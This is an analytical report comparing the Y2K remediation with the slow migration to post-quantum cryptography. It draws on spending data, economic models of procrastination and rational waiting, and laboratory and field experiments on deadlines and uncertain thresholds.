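| Year | Federal agencies, fiscal year ($ million) | Whole country, calendar year ($ billion) |
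|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Not included | 4.6 |
| 1996 | 65 | 15.5 |
| 1997 | 815 | 27.3 |
| 1998 | 2,622 | 31.9 |
| 1999 | 4,130 | 28.9 |
| 2000 | 751 | 5.2 |
| 2001 | Not included | 0.6 |
| Total | 8,382 | 114 |

Federal Reserve analysts separately estimated private Y2K spending at $50 billion from 1998 to 2000, based on companies' SEC filings. They thought this figure was probably too low.

The federal estimate of Y2K repair costs kept rising as agencies learned more about their systems. Washington Technology's *Year 2000* (1999) gives OMB's spring figure as $6.8 billion, more than $2 billion above its April 1998 estimate. The December total was another $1.6 billion higher. The $7.1 billion estimate for the federal post-quantum migration will probably rise too, since it is also based on incomplete inventories.

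### Late starters and missed targets

Knowing the date didn't make people start early. By the end of September 1997, with 27 months left, federal agencies had spent only about a tenth of the eventual total. The low spending was partly reasonable, because testing was expensive and came near the end. But only 12 of the 24 largest agencies had finished assessing their systems by then, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost.

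Not all banks were early either. In 1997 two senators asked the six federal financial regulators how ready they and their industries were, and the replies "raised serious questions", according to the Senate committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. In February 1999, ten months before the date, the committee still found that many organisations critical to public safety were not fully working on the problem, according to extracts reposted by the Co-Intelligence Institute.

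Eleven of the 24 large agencies missed OMB's March 1999 target for repairing all their mission-critical systems, though 93% of these systems across the government were ready. OMB told Congress that 163 civilian and 245 defence systems had later completion dates. By mid-December, only eight systems were unfinished. Agencies had treated the March target as movable, but almost all of them met the fixed deadline of 1 January 2000.

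A late start also left fewer ways to catch up. In December 1998 an OMB official said that agencies were "probably maxed out" with the staff and contractors they had, according to Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998). To meet the March target, they would have to hire more people or contract out more work.

Smaller organisations were further behind. Two weeks before the date, OMB reported that 40 of 49 small federal agencies had finished their mission-critical systems, and that 41 of 55 states and territories were ready to run ten important federally supported programmes, such as Medicaid and food stamps. It was still concerned about local governments and small businesses. In an October 1999 survey of small and medium-sized chemical firms, 4% thought a catastrophe at their own plant was possible in the worst case.

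Some of the delay was deliberate. Brown and Campbell cite a survey in which about 10% of businesses planned to fix equipment with embedded chips only after it failed. Waiting could cost much less than searching for faults beforehand if a device only needed to be switched off and on again. Brown and Campbell also argue that a small firm in a competitive market had good reason to risk waiting, because it couldn't pass the cost of repairs on to its customers.

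Other countries often started even later. About 120 sent delegates to the United Nations' first Y2K meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen thought probably half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended a meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort. The date limited how long they could delay, because no country could postpone it.

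### Was the spending necessary?

On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, but staff fixed most of the faults quickly. Italy, Spain and Russia also had few serious failures, though most analysts agreed they had spent less per person than the United States. Critics could therefore argue that much of the $100 billion may have been unnecessary.

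The Senate Special Committee gives several possible explanations. US organisations used more computers, and connected them in more complicated ways, so they had more to repair. Countries that began late could use tools and advice that others had already paid for, and did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies fixed their own foreign plants. Many organisations switched to manual operation, or set their clocks back, which only postponed the fault.

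Countries also had little reason to admit to failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, though reliable news services had described incidents in many of them. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said people overseas were embarrassed and kept quiet (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

These replies weaken the comparison between countries, but they don't prove that the US spent the right amount. The committee didn't measure how much each factor mattered, and it had spent two years urging organisations to act. Failures that a country could keep quiet about were probably not disasters. If setting back a clock or switching to manual operation was enough in one country, some American organisations could presumably have done the same and spent less.

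The evidence that some repairs were needed is better. Brown and Campbell report that tests at some electric power plants found errors that could have forced a plant to shut down if left unfixed. The embedded chips are the clearest case of spending that looks excessive in hindsight, because the expected failure rate was at least 2,000 times too high. But managers had to decide before they had the test results, and a power company that guessed wrong could have left a city without electricity.

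Some of the Y2K repairs did prevent failures, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that the whole effort was a waste, though that doesn't mean every dollar was justified. The spending is relevant to delay because it shows how much effort a fixed date can prompt, but it doesn't show whether that was the right amount. Some organisations may have overspent because a failure on that day would have been so public.

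### How Y2K differs from the post-quantum migration

| | Y2K | Post-quantum migration |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of date | 1 January 2000, with some failures before and after | Unknown |
| Testability | Staff could set clocks forward and watch for faults | Staff can test the new methods in their systems, but can't stage a full quantum attack |
| Visibility of failure | Usually a wrong result or a system that stopped | An attacker could read data without leaving a trace |
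| Adversary | None | Anyone with access to a CRQC |
| Retroactive harm | None | Attackers can decrypt data they recorded years earlier |
| Availability of a fix | Known from the start, and mostly a change to how programs handled dates | Official standards only since August 2024, with larger keys and signatures |

IYQ's *What Y2K Can Teach Us About Q-Day* (2025) blames the lack of urgency about Q-Day above all on the lack of a clear deadline. That is plausible, but the article also gives another reason: Y2K was mundane and easy to understand, while many executives associate quantum computers with science fiction.

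The visibility of the harm could matter as much as its date. A company that ignored Y2K risked being unable to send bills or pay its staff, and its managers would have known within days. If a foreign government decrypts a hospital's old records, the hospital may never find out, and its patients will suffer most of the harm. Even if everyone knew that Q-Day would be 1 January 2035, a hospital might spend less on preventing that harm than on preventing a breakdown of its own systems.

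The Y2K problem was also much easier to demonstrate. An IT manager could set the clock forward on a copy of the payroll system and show the board what happened. TechTarget's *Is post-quantum cryptography the next Y2K?* points out that nobody can yet fully test a system against a quantum attack. A manager today can show that ML-KEM works with the company's software, but this doesn't show the board what would happen without it.

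Programmers could have started Y2K repairs in 1990 if their managers had asked, but organisations had no final post-quantum standards to install until August 2024, so part of their slow start is a reasonable wait. Y2K managers also had to wait for some suppliers, and GAO expected that some repaired commercial products would not be available until late 1998 or early 1999. The work was largely over once the repairs were finished, whereas Ivezic argues in *Q-Day (Y2Q) vs. Y2K* that organisations will have to stay ready to replace their new cryptography if someone finds a flaw.

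The quantum threat should make organisations act sooner than Y2K did, because it involves an adversary and retroactive harm. Systems repaired by the Y2K deadline suffered no damage, but Zhang, Miranskyy and Rjaibi (2019) note in *Quantum Advantage and Y2K Bug* that existing encrypted data is already at risk. If organisations responded only to the size and timing of the harm, those with long-lived secrets would have moved first and fastest. The small amount of practical work so far suggests that organisations give little weight to harm they can't see.

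Some of these differences depend on the date. Testers could find Y2K faults by setting a clock forward because a date caused them, and media coverage could build towards a particular New Year's Eve. More than 85% of the public was concerned about Y2K in 1999, while only 25% to 30% recognise the quantum threat now, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*. Public concern might have put more pressure on organisations, but the approaching date was probably one reason for that concern. With only two cases and so many differences between them, the comparison can't show how much of the delay is due to the missing date.

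The post-quantum migration may not be behind where the Y2K repair was at the same stage. The same paper treats the start of 2031, just after the US deadline for key establishment, as the equivalent of 1 January 2000. On that timeline, its chart shows public awareness ahead of Y2K and implementation at a similar level. The chart is weak evidence because its curves are illustrative reconstructions and all the paper's authors have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products.

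IDC's spending figures support the same conclusion, however. On the paper's scale, the end of 2026 corresponds to the end of 1995, when US organisations had spent about 4% of what they would eventually spend on Y2K. Spending more than tripled in 1996. A similar jump in post-quantum spending in 2027 would suggest that organisations can mobilise without knowing when Q-Day will come, although the official deadlines might be much of the reason.

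## Why an undated threat is put off: two models

An economic model can isolate the effect of the date because an economist can keep everything else the same, which the comparison with Y2K doesn't allow. Two kinds of model predict delay when a threat has no date. In the first, a planner gives this quarter's costs too much weight and keeps breaking their own plans. In the second, a planner waits because waiting is cheaper. A policy that set a deadline would help the first planner but cost the second money.

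### Present bias

Present bias means giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight relative to all later ones. In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They argue that almost everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most people asked on 1 April would put the work off.

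A model of present bias multiplies every future cost and benefit by a factor b, between 0 and 1, and leaves present ones unchanged. A planner with b = 1 has no present bias. Because b applies equally to next quarter and next year, it affects choices between now and later, but not choices between two later dates.

Say a company can replace its old cryptography in any quarter at a cost of c, and each quarter of delay brings an expected loss of d. If the planner does the job now, it costs c. If they wait a quarter, they face both d and c, but both lie in the future, so waiting feels like a cost of b(c + d). Leaving aside ordinary interest, the planner postpones the job whenever

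c > b(c + d)

Suppose a job costs 100, the planner has b = 0.8, and there is a 2% chance each quarter of a break that would cost the company 1,000. The expected loss d is then 20 per quarter. Waiting a quarter brings the expected total to 120, but the planner values this at 0.8 × 120 = 96, which is less than 100, and so waits. An unbiased planner would compare 100 with 120 and start at once.

The numbers are the same next quarter, so the planner waits again. Each postponement feels like a saving of 4 but carries an expected loss of 20. After 20 quarters, the chance that the break has come is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The planner never chose to accept that risk. If they had to choose between doing the job now and never doing it, they would do it now, because the expected loss over those five years is about 330, and even to them it feels like a loss of more than 260.

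This planner starts only if d is at least 25, which means at least a 2.5% chance of a break each quarter. The latest expert survey's ten-year estimates of 28% and 49% equal about 0.8% and 1.7% a quarter if spread evenly, so the 2% in the example is slightly high, and a lower chance makes waiting more tempting. The chance will probably rise as quantum computers improve, but perhaps too slowly to make the planner start in time. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fitted curves to the survey's estimates. Even on the curve for the higher estimates, the chance of a break in the coming quarter doesn't reach 2.5% for about 11 years, by which time the break is more likely than not to have happened already.

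### Planners who foresee their own delay

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish "sophisticated" people, who know they will be biased in future, from "naive" people, who expect to behave better next time. In one of their examples, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn, and b is one half.

An unbiased person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. To a naive person, missing a film worth 3 today feels worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. They go to the cinema, make the same mistake on the next two Saturdays, and miss the best film. A sophisticated person also sees the first film, but writes the report on the second Saturday. They know that if they wait, they will choose the film worth 8 on the third Saturday and have to miss the one worth 13.

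The naive person finishes the report on the fourth Saturday because it is the last one available. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin removed the last date and found that a naive person could then delay forever, while a sophisticated person would still act fairly soon. In the company example, a sophisticated planner would accept a delay of one quarter but not two, because a two-quarter delay would feel like 0.8 × 140, or 112, which is worse than doing the job now. If they expect to put the job off again next quarter, they do it now, so they always start this quarter or next.

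A planner who is even slightly overconfident about their future self-control may never do the job. Suppose their b is 0.8, but they believe it will be 0.84 from next quarter on. They expect that next quarter they will compare 100 for acting at once with 0.84 × 120, or 100.8, for waiting, and will therefore do the job. So they put it off, expecting to delay by only one quarter, and next quarter they do the same. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of overconfidence, however small, there are jobs a person will put off forever.

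They acknowledge that external deadlines stop this in real life, and that people may learn from their broken promises, though they suspect this learning is slow. A company can learn from the minutes of past meetings, but a new head of security may be as hopeful as the last one.

Having a better option can also make delay worse. Suppose a company expects to lose 25 a quarter, and a basic upgrade costs 60 and cuts the loss to 5. If that were the only option, a planner with b = 0.8 would do it at once, because waiting a quarter would feel like 0.8 × (60 + 20), or 64. Now a supplier offers a thorough upgrade that costs 150 and removes the whole loss. Over ten years this is cheaper, since the basic upgrade would leave losses of 200. A naive planner therefore chooses the thorough upgrade, but starting it next quarter feels like 0.8 × (150 + 25), or 140, which is less than 150. The planner puts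 it off every quarter for the same reason, and the company ends up with neither upgrade.

Organisations moving to post-quantum cryptography face a similar choice. They can protect their most exposed connections first, or plan a complete redesign that makes every algorithm easy to change. Insisting on the redesign may leave a company less secure, even if it is the better plan.

### When the planner knows the date

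Suppose instead that everyone knows the break will come at the start of quarter 20. The break still costs 1,000, and nothing is lost before then. The job takes one quarter. In quarter 10, doing the job now costs 100, but doing it next quarter feels like it costs 80, so a biased planner waits. In quarter 19, the planner must choose between paying 100 now and a loss that feels like 800, so even a naive planner does the job.

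Biased planners who know the deadline leave the work until the last safe moment. An unbiased planner might not start much earlier, because the company can earn interest on the budget in the meantime. A late start before a known deadline is therefore poor evidence of bias.

The two planners differ more in how much spare time they leave. If the job might overrun by a quarter, starting in quarter 18 removes the danger. The planner with b = 0.8 starts then only if the chance of an overrun is at least 2.5%. An unbiased planner starts then whenever the chance is high enough for the risk to outweigh a quarter's interest.

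Since most large IT projects have more than a 2.5% chance of overrunning, even a biased planner should leave some spare time. They would normally miss the date only if they also underestimated the work. *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Campbell, 2025) describes the migration as a complex, multi-year undertaking, which makes the work easy to underestimate. A company that allows one quarter for a job that takes three will still be vulnerable when the break comes, even though it knew the date.

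### When waiting is the right decision

Even a planner with no bias may wait. Pindyck gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building it only if the price rises is worth $386.

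The firm should therefore wait, even though the factory would be profitable today. The extra $86 is the value of keeping the option not to build, and that option has value because the firm can't get its money back once it has built the factory. Waiting also means losing the first year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, those sales would be worth more than the option, and the firm should build at once.

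Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found in simulations that it could be right to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. So a company may accept that the post-quantum migration is worthwhile and still have a good reason not to start this year.

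One such reason is a falling price. If suppliers cut the price of the company's job from 100 to 75 over the next quarter, and a quarter's delay costs 20, waiting brings the total to 95. Even an unbiased planner then waits, and keeps waiting as long as the price falls by more than 20 a quarter. A bank whose supplier has promised a cheap firmware upgrade is in roughly this position.

Ur Rehman (2026) argues in *The Financial Impact of Delaying PQC Migration* that prices will also rise as schedules tighten and demand for resources grows. An unbiased planner who believed this would start sooner, but a biased one might not. If the cost doubled over ten years, as in BCG's estimate, it would rise by only about 1.7 in the first three months. To the biased planner, waiting would then feel like 0.8 × 121.7, or about 97, which is still less than 100.

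The other good reason to wait is to learn something. *Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks* (Robertson, Brooke and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 15 Dutch experts from government, industry and research, where one question was why users should make the effort now if different standards might come out later and leave them non-compliant. In the company example, waiting a quarter costs 20 but could save the company from paying 100 twice. An unbiased planner should therefore wait only if there is more than a 20% chance that the standards will change in the coming quarter and make the company redo the whole job.

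A 20% chance each quarter is hard to defend now that NIST has published its final standards, even though researchers are still looking for weaknesses in the new methods. If the company makes its systems crypto-agile, a second change would also cost much less than 100, so the chance would have to be even higher.

"Harvest now, decrypt later" attacks weaken the case for waiting. The firm in Pindyck's model can wait and build the same factory next year, but a company that delays migrating can't take back files that an attacker has already recorded. Shaw cites Simon Baradziej's argument that delay gradually reduces the benefit of migrating when attackers are intercepting data.

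### How to tell the two apart

From outside, a company that waits for a good reason looks much like one that procrastinates. Some observations could separate them:

| Observation | Present bias | Rational waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The planned start date moves | It slips repeatedly, with no new information | It moves when prices, standards or forecasts change |
| The price stops falling | The planner may go on waiting; in the example, at any price above 80 | The planner starts |
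| The board offers to commit next year's budget irrevocably | A planner who foresees delay accepts | The planner prefers to keep the choice open |
| A supplier offers a more thorough upgrade | The planner may drop the basic upgrade and do neither | The planner may switch upgrades, but eventually does one |

Economists often look for people who pay to restrict their own future choices, since someone with consistent preferences would have no reason to do so. This method finds only people who foresee their own delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that naive people can also be identified, when they end up with something worse in every respect than an option they turned down. In their example, someone could do a job today at no cost for a benefit of 1. They wait because next period the job will cost 5 and bring a benefit of 8. When the time comes, the immediate cost of 5 deters them, and in the last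 period they have to do the job at a cost of 1 for no benefit.

The evidence from organisations is mixed. Hong Kong's banks said they depended on suppliers that had no clear plans, which fits rational waiting. But falling prices can't explain why about half of the respondents to Axiad's survey had never formally tested their public servers, even though a test costs very little. Present bias could explain this, but so could ignorance or a lack of interest. Records of when companies planned to start and why they changed the date would be better evidence than either survey.

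In another paper, on long-term projects, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people may put effort into a project and still procrastinate and never finish it. A company could spend a year on a cryptographic inventory and then put off the migration every quarter after that.

### What a model of one person leaves out

These models describe one person who pays for the job and also suffers the loss. In an organisation, those are often different people, and delay can result even if none of them is biased.

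A manager who expects to leave in a year faces about a 7.8% chance of a break in those four quarters, and so an expected loss of about 78. If they care only about what happens while they are there, it isn't worth spending 100 to avoid that loss. It would be worthwhile for a manager who expected to stay for six quarters. But if each successor also stays for only a year, none of them will spend the 100.

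Customers may also bear much of the loss. If they bear 80% of it in the company example, the company's expected loss falls from 20 to 4 a quarter, and a very mild bias is then enough to cause delay. A planner with b = 0.95 would start at once if the company bore the whole loss, because waiting would feel like 114. If the company bears only a fifth, waiting feels like 0.95 × 104, or 98.8, so the planner postpones. A participant in the Dutch workshop suggested that some organisations might not care about their users' confidentiality until supervisors forced them to.

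Companies may also wait for each other. Suppose a bank and a payment network would each have to spend 100 to switch to post-quantum cryptography, and the link between them is safe only when both have switched. Each would then avoid a loss of 20 a quarter, but if the bank switches alone, it spends 100 and gains nothing. Each therefore does what it expects the other to do, so both may wait without either making a mistake.

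*On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024) argues that organisations can't carry out migration steps in parallel when groups of systems depend on one another. It compares the problem with the move to IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, which took more than 20 years while operators worked around the old system's limits. It concludes that a fast transition seems to need a strong incentive, though one slow transition can't show which kind of incentive would have been enough.

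### Which predictions depend on the missing date

If the harm would come all at once, the prediction that a naive planner will delay forever depends on the date being unknown. Forged signatures are close to this case, because an attacker can't produce them until a CRQC exists. If everyone knew when that would be, even a naive planner would eventually reach a quarter in which waiting was clearly worse than acting.

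When data is being harvested, a naive planner can keep delaying even if they know the date. Suppose Q-Day is known to be eight years away, and a company sends files that must stay secret for ten. Every quarter of delay exposes another quarter's files, so the planner faces a steady loss d, just as in the undated example. If d is small enough, they can go on postponing until Q-Day, because the last safe moment has already passed and there is no final quarter in which they must decide.

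Shaw's model of four software systems also suggests that the date matters less for this kind of harm. For the main data studied in each system, the date of the first CRQC accounted for 3% to 17% of the uncertainty in the quantum cost of delay. The value of the data and the amount of new data each year accounted for 73% to 91%. Shaw assumed these inputs instead of collecting them from organisations, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

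A known date wouldn't make a company care more about its customers' losses or stop a planner from waiting for a lower price. It could even weaken some managers' reasons to act. When the date is unknown, every manager faces a small chance of a break while in charge. If the break is certain to come in quarter 20, a manager who leaves in quarter 12 faces none, and whoever is in charge near the end has to deal with the whole problem. This may partly explain why so many organisations started their Y2K repairs late.

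A shared date would probably help most where companies are waiting for each other. The bank and the payment network could still both fail to act, but each would have good reason to expect the other to be ready in time. The date doesn't have to be Q-Day. Someone at the Dutch workshop said that if regulators could "put a dot on the horizon", each industry could work out when to start.

A regulator can also increase the penalty for delay over time, whereas the expected penalty from an undated threat with a steady 2% chance does not grow. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) found in *Incentives for procrastinators* that when the person setting the incentives can't see how burdensome the task is, the best incentives for procrastinators typically punish delay more heavily as time passes.

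But a single date can't suit every organisation. *GAUGE* (2026) considers a 2035 cut-off for the old methods with a three-year migration window. It estimates the chance of exposure at about 18% for data that must stay secret for five years, and about 83% for data that must stay secret for thirty. The figures depend on the forecast for Q-Day, but any date late enough to be convenient for organisations with short-lived data will leave long-lived data at greater risk.

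## Experiments on deadlines and unknown dates

In the models, a known date can make even a naive planner finish the job. Experiments with real people support deadlines much less clearly, and in September 2026 a journal retracted the best-known study favouring them. In other experiments, which are closer to the problem of Q-Day, a group has to prevent a shared loss without knowing how much effort that will take, or without knowing how long it has.

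### The retracted study

In one of the two main experiments in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002), 99 professionals on a course at MIT each wrote three short papers. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own and lost marks if they missed them. Grades averaged about 89 in the section with imposed deadlines and 86 in the other.

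In the other experiment, 60 students each proofread three texts for 10 cents per error found, minus $1 for each day late. Some had a deadline every week, some chose their own deadlines, and some had only a final deadline after three weeks. The students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest. People who want governments to set migration milestones could cite this result.

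Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 120 students in 2024 and 124 in 2025, at double the original pay, and did not reproduce the original result. The type of deadline made no measurable difference to errors found, days late or earnings. The group with imposed deadlines handed in the most work in the 2025 run but, according to an earlier draft of the paper, the least in the 2024 run, which suggests that chance produced both results.

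Hyndman also had the original data, which Ariely had sent him in 2006. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) analysed the proofreading file in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, on their blog Data Colada. Of the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 had found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts as another student. Students who did well on one text did hardly any better than others on the next. The bloggers concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they concluded that someone had also altered 13 final grades in the data from the MIT course.

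The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, after Wertenbroch asked it to (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*). Wertenbroch says he never had access to the data. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened.

The original study therefore provides no evidence that deadlines help. The replication is also weaker evidence against them than it looks, because Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size, about 40 students per group, to detect effects as large as those in the original data. They could easily have missed a modest benefit.

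### Interim deadlines that reduced completion

The same two economists had already found that deadlines could do harm. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, gave 197 students in New York two weeks to alphabetize three long lists of words, at $15 for each correct list. One group had only the final date, one had evenly spaced deadlines, and one could set its own. Students earned nothing for a list if they missed its deadline.

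Students with only a final date completed 47.0% of their lists. Those with imposed deadlines completed 40.6%, and those who could set their own completed 36.8%. Only the difference between 47.0% and 36.8% is statistically significant. Depending on the session, between 33% and 62% of the students who could set a deadline for the first list chose to do so.

The deadlines did bring work forward. Completions jumped just before each one, and by the first two deadlines the group with imposed deadlines had finished at least as many lists as the group with only a final date. But many students started late, made mistakes, and ran out of time to correct them. Those who gave up on one list rarely tried the next. Students with only a final date could still finish lists after the other group's deadlines had passed.

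In a simpler version with one list and one week, 57.1% of the students who could set a deadline finished, compared with 45.6% of those who couldn't. With 81 students, that difference could be due to chance.

Hyndman and Bisin describe a similar result from Burger, Charness and Lynham, who in 2011 offered students $95 to spend 75 hours studying over five weeks. About 40% of the students with weekly targets succeeded, compared with over 60% of those without.

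The payment rules probably explain part of the harm. A student who finished a list a day late earned nothing, even though the list was just as correct. But a bank that moves its payment gateway to ML-KEM six months late still protects everything it sends from then on. In the proofreading replication, where lateness only reduced the pay, interim deadlines made no measurable difference. These experiments give stronger evidence against penalties that make late work worthless than against milestones in general.

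The experiments also don't compare people who know the final date with people who don't, which is the comparison that matters most for Q-Day. Every student had a final date, including those in the groups labelled "no deadlines", so the experiments test whether milestones help people who already know when the work must end.

### A month did worse than no date at all

For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) posted letters to 3,276 people on New Zealand's electoral roll, asking them to complete a five-minute online survey. The researchers would give $10 to charity for each completed survey. A third of the letters gave people about a week to reply, a third gave about a month, and a third mentioned no deadline.

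The response rate was 6.59% with a one-week deadline, 5.53% with a one-month deadline and 8.32% with no deadline. Most of the difference appeared in the first three days, when 41 people without a deadline replied, compared with 34 who had a week and 21 who had a month. Only three people without a deadline replied after more than a month, so late replies don't explain that group's higher response rate. Knowles and colleagues suggest that people given a month felt free to put the survey off, and some then forgot it.

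The one-month and no-deadline groups, of about 1,070 people each, differed by 30 replies. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred tries. The one-week and one-month groups differed by only 11 replies, which could easily be chance. The paper reports both differences as significant, but its calculation treats the letters as three clusters, one for each mailing, which is too few for the method to be reliable.

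An older experiment found the opposite effect of setting no deadline. Knowles and colleagues report that Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 in 1992 to return a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline.

The two experiments differ in that one paid the student and the other paid a charity. People may also read a missing date differently depending on who is asking. A letter from a charity researcher that mentions no deadline may suggest that the sender would like an answer now. Nobody would read the lack of a date for Q-Day that way, so the New Zealand result is a poor reason to think that organisations will act faster without a date.

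Findings on long deadlines are more consistent. Knowles and colleagues also describe a 2014 experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky, in which 59% of people completed a survey when they had two days, compared with 42% when they had 21 days. Reminders raised completion by 15 percentage points with the short deadline and by 31 with the long one. However, a study of a Danish charity's appeals found that deadline length had no effect on donations. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Deadlines and procrastination*, Knowles and Servátka advise giving people enough time to finish a task but not so much that they put it off and forget.

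A government that announces a single date ten years away may therefore get less early work than it hopes for. Taubinsky's result suggests that one remedy is to keep the distant date and ask for regular progress reports.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

People could do all of these tasks alone, but part of the post-quantum migration is a group problem. Economists who study climate change have designed games in which a group must prevent a shared loss.

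Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip given to the group paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

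If everyone gives 15 chips, each player spends €6, receives €7.50, and ends up with €32.50. If one player gives only 10, they save €5, but the group falls short at 145 chips and that player ends up with €22.25. Nobody gains by giving less as long as the others give 15.

Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computer picks it at random after everyone has contributed. To be sure of avoiding the loss, all ten players must give 20 chips each, which leaves each of them with €30. If one player gives only 10, that player keeps an extra €10, and the group's 190 chips leave a 10% chance of the loss, so the player can expect about €38. Everyone has the same incentive, but if all ten give only 10, the group has 100 chips, the loss is practically certain, and each player ends up with €20.

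The students could discuss targets and make pledges before they paid, but the pledges were not binding.

| What the players didn't know | Average pledged per group | Average given per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was hidden | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

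Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. When the threshold was unknown, players pledged slightly more than when it was known, but gave about half as much. Two groups failed with a known threshold, and in each a single player gave far less than they had pledged.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether the amount of uncertainty matters. In the first game, the threshold lay somewhere in a range of 100 chips, so one more chip cut the risk by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the person who paid €1 for it. If the range were only 15 chips wide, the same chip would cut the risk by almost seven points, which would be worth the €1 it cost. Theory therefore predicts that groups will cooperate when the range is narrower than a certain width and that cooperation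 will collapse when it is wider. Behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that width, so a better forecast may have no effect on a group unless it narrows the range that far.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

These results don't directly explain the slow response to Q-Day, because the players knew exactly when they had to pay but not how many chips would be enough. An organisation planning its migration can work out what it has to replace, even if the inventory takes years, but it can't find out when it has to finish.

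### When nobody knows how much time is left

In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues kept the target fixed but did not tell players when the game would end. Groups of six had to collect 120 units. Each player started with 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each round. If the group was short when the game ended, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose whatever they had left.

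One set of groups knew the game would last ten rounds. For a second set, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onward. For the third set, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the sixth onward. The average length was ten rounds in all three versions, and the players knew this.

A group in which everyone gives 2 each round collects 12 a round and reaches 120 in round ten. That is enough if the game is certain to last ten rounds. In the most uncertain version, the game has a 59% chance of ending sooner. If it stops after round six, the group has only 72. To reach 120 by then, the group would have to collect 20 a round, close to the maximum of 24.

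The less certain the end was, the more players gave in the first five rounds. Groups with a known end gave about 12 a round, dipping slightly after the halfway point and recovering in round ten. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a simulation of a similar game with a known end, found that players put off paying as long as they could.

Giving earlier did not always lead to success. About two thirds of the groups succeeded when they knew when the game would end or faced mild uncertainty, but a smaller share did in the most uncertain version. Uncertainty also made contributions less equal, with fewer players giving exactly their fair share of 20. In the successful groups with an uncertain end, players tended to give more after the others had given more. Each version had only 12 to 15 groups, so the differences in success rates are rough.

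This experiment is the most like the wait for Q-Day. People who didn't know when the game would end started sooner, which counts against the idea that a missing date is enough to cause delay. Contributions were also uneven, as they appear to be in the post-quantum migration.

However, the players knew the exact odds, which no security manager does, and the game was over within minutes or hours. It isn't clear how much knowing the odds matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments with unknown thresholds, and reports that hiding the odds as well as the threshold made groups do worse in some studies and had no significant effect in others. The players also saw after every round how much the group had given, whereas a bank often can't tell how far its suppliers have migrated.

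### From students to organisations

Organisations probably make some of the same mistakes as the students. Bisin and Hyndman's students misjudged a task that usually took less than an hour, and a company is likely to do worse with a migration that involves hundreds of systems and several suppliers. A deadline that encourages a late start could therefore be at least as dangerous for a company. Forgetting is less of a problem for organisations because an auditor can ask about an unfinished project every year, although a project can still be forgotten when the manager who proposed it leaves.

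The finding that people give up after missing a deadline seems the least likely to apply to organisations. The US agencies that missed the March 1999 target for their Y2K repairs carried on, and finished almost all their systems in time. They had more reason to continue than a student who stood to lose at most $15 by abandoning a word list, since an agency that abandoned its repairs might have been unable to pay benefits. The agencies also faced regular checks and a fixed final date. Their record suggests that an organisation can miss an interim date without much harm if the work still has to be done and somebody keeps checking.

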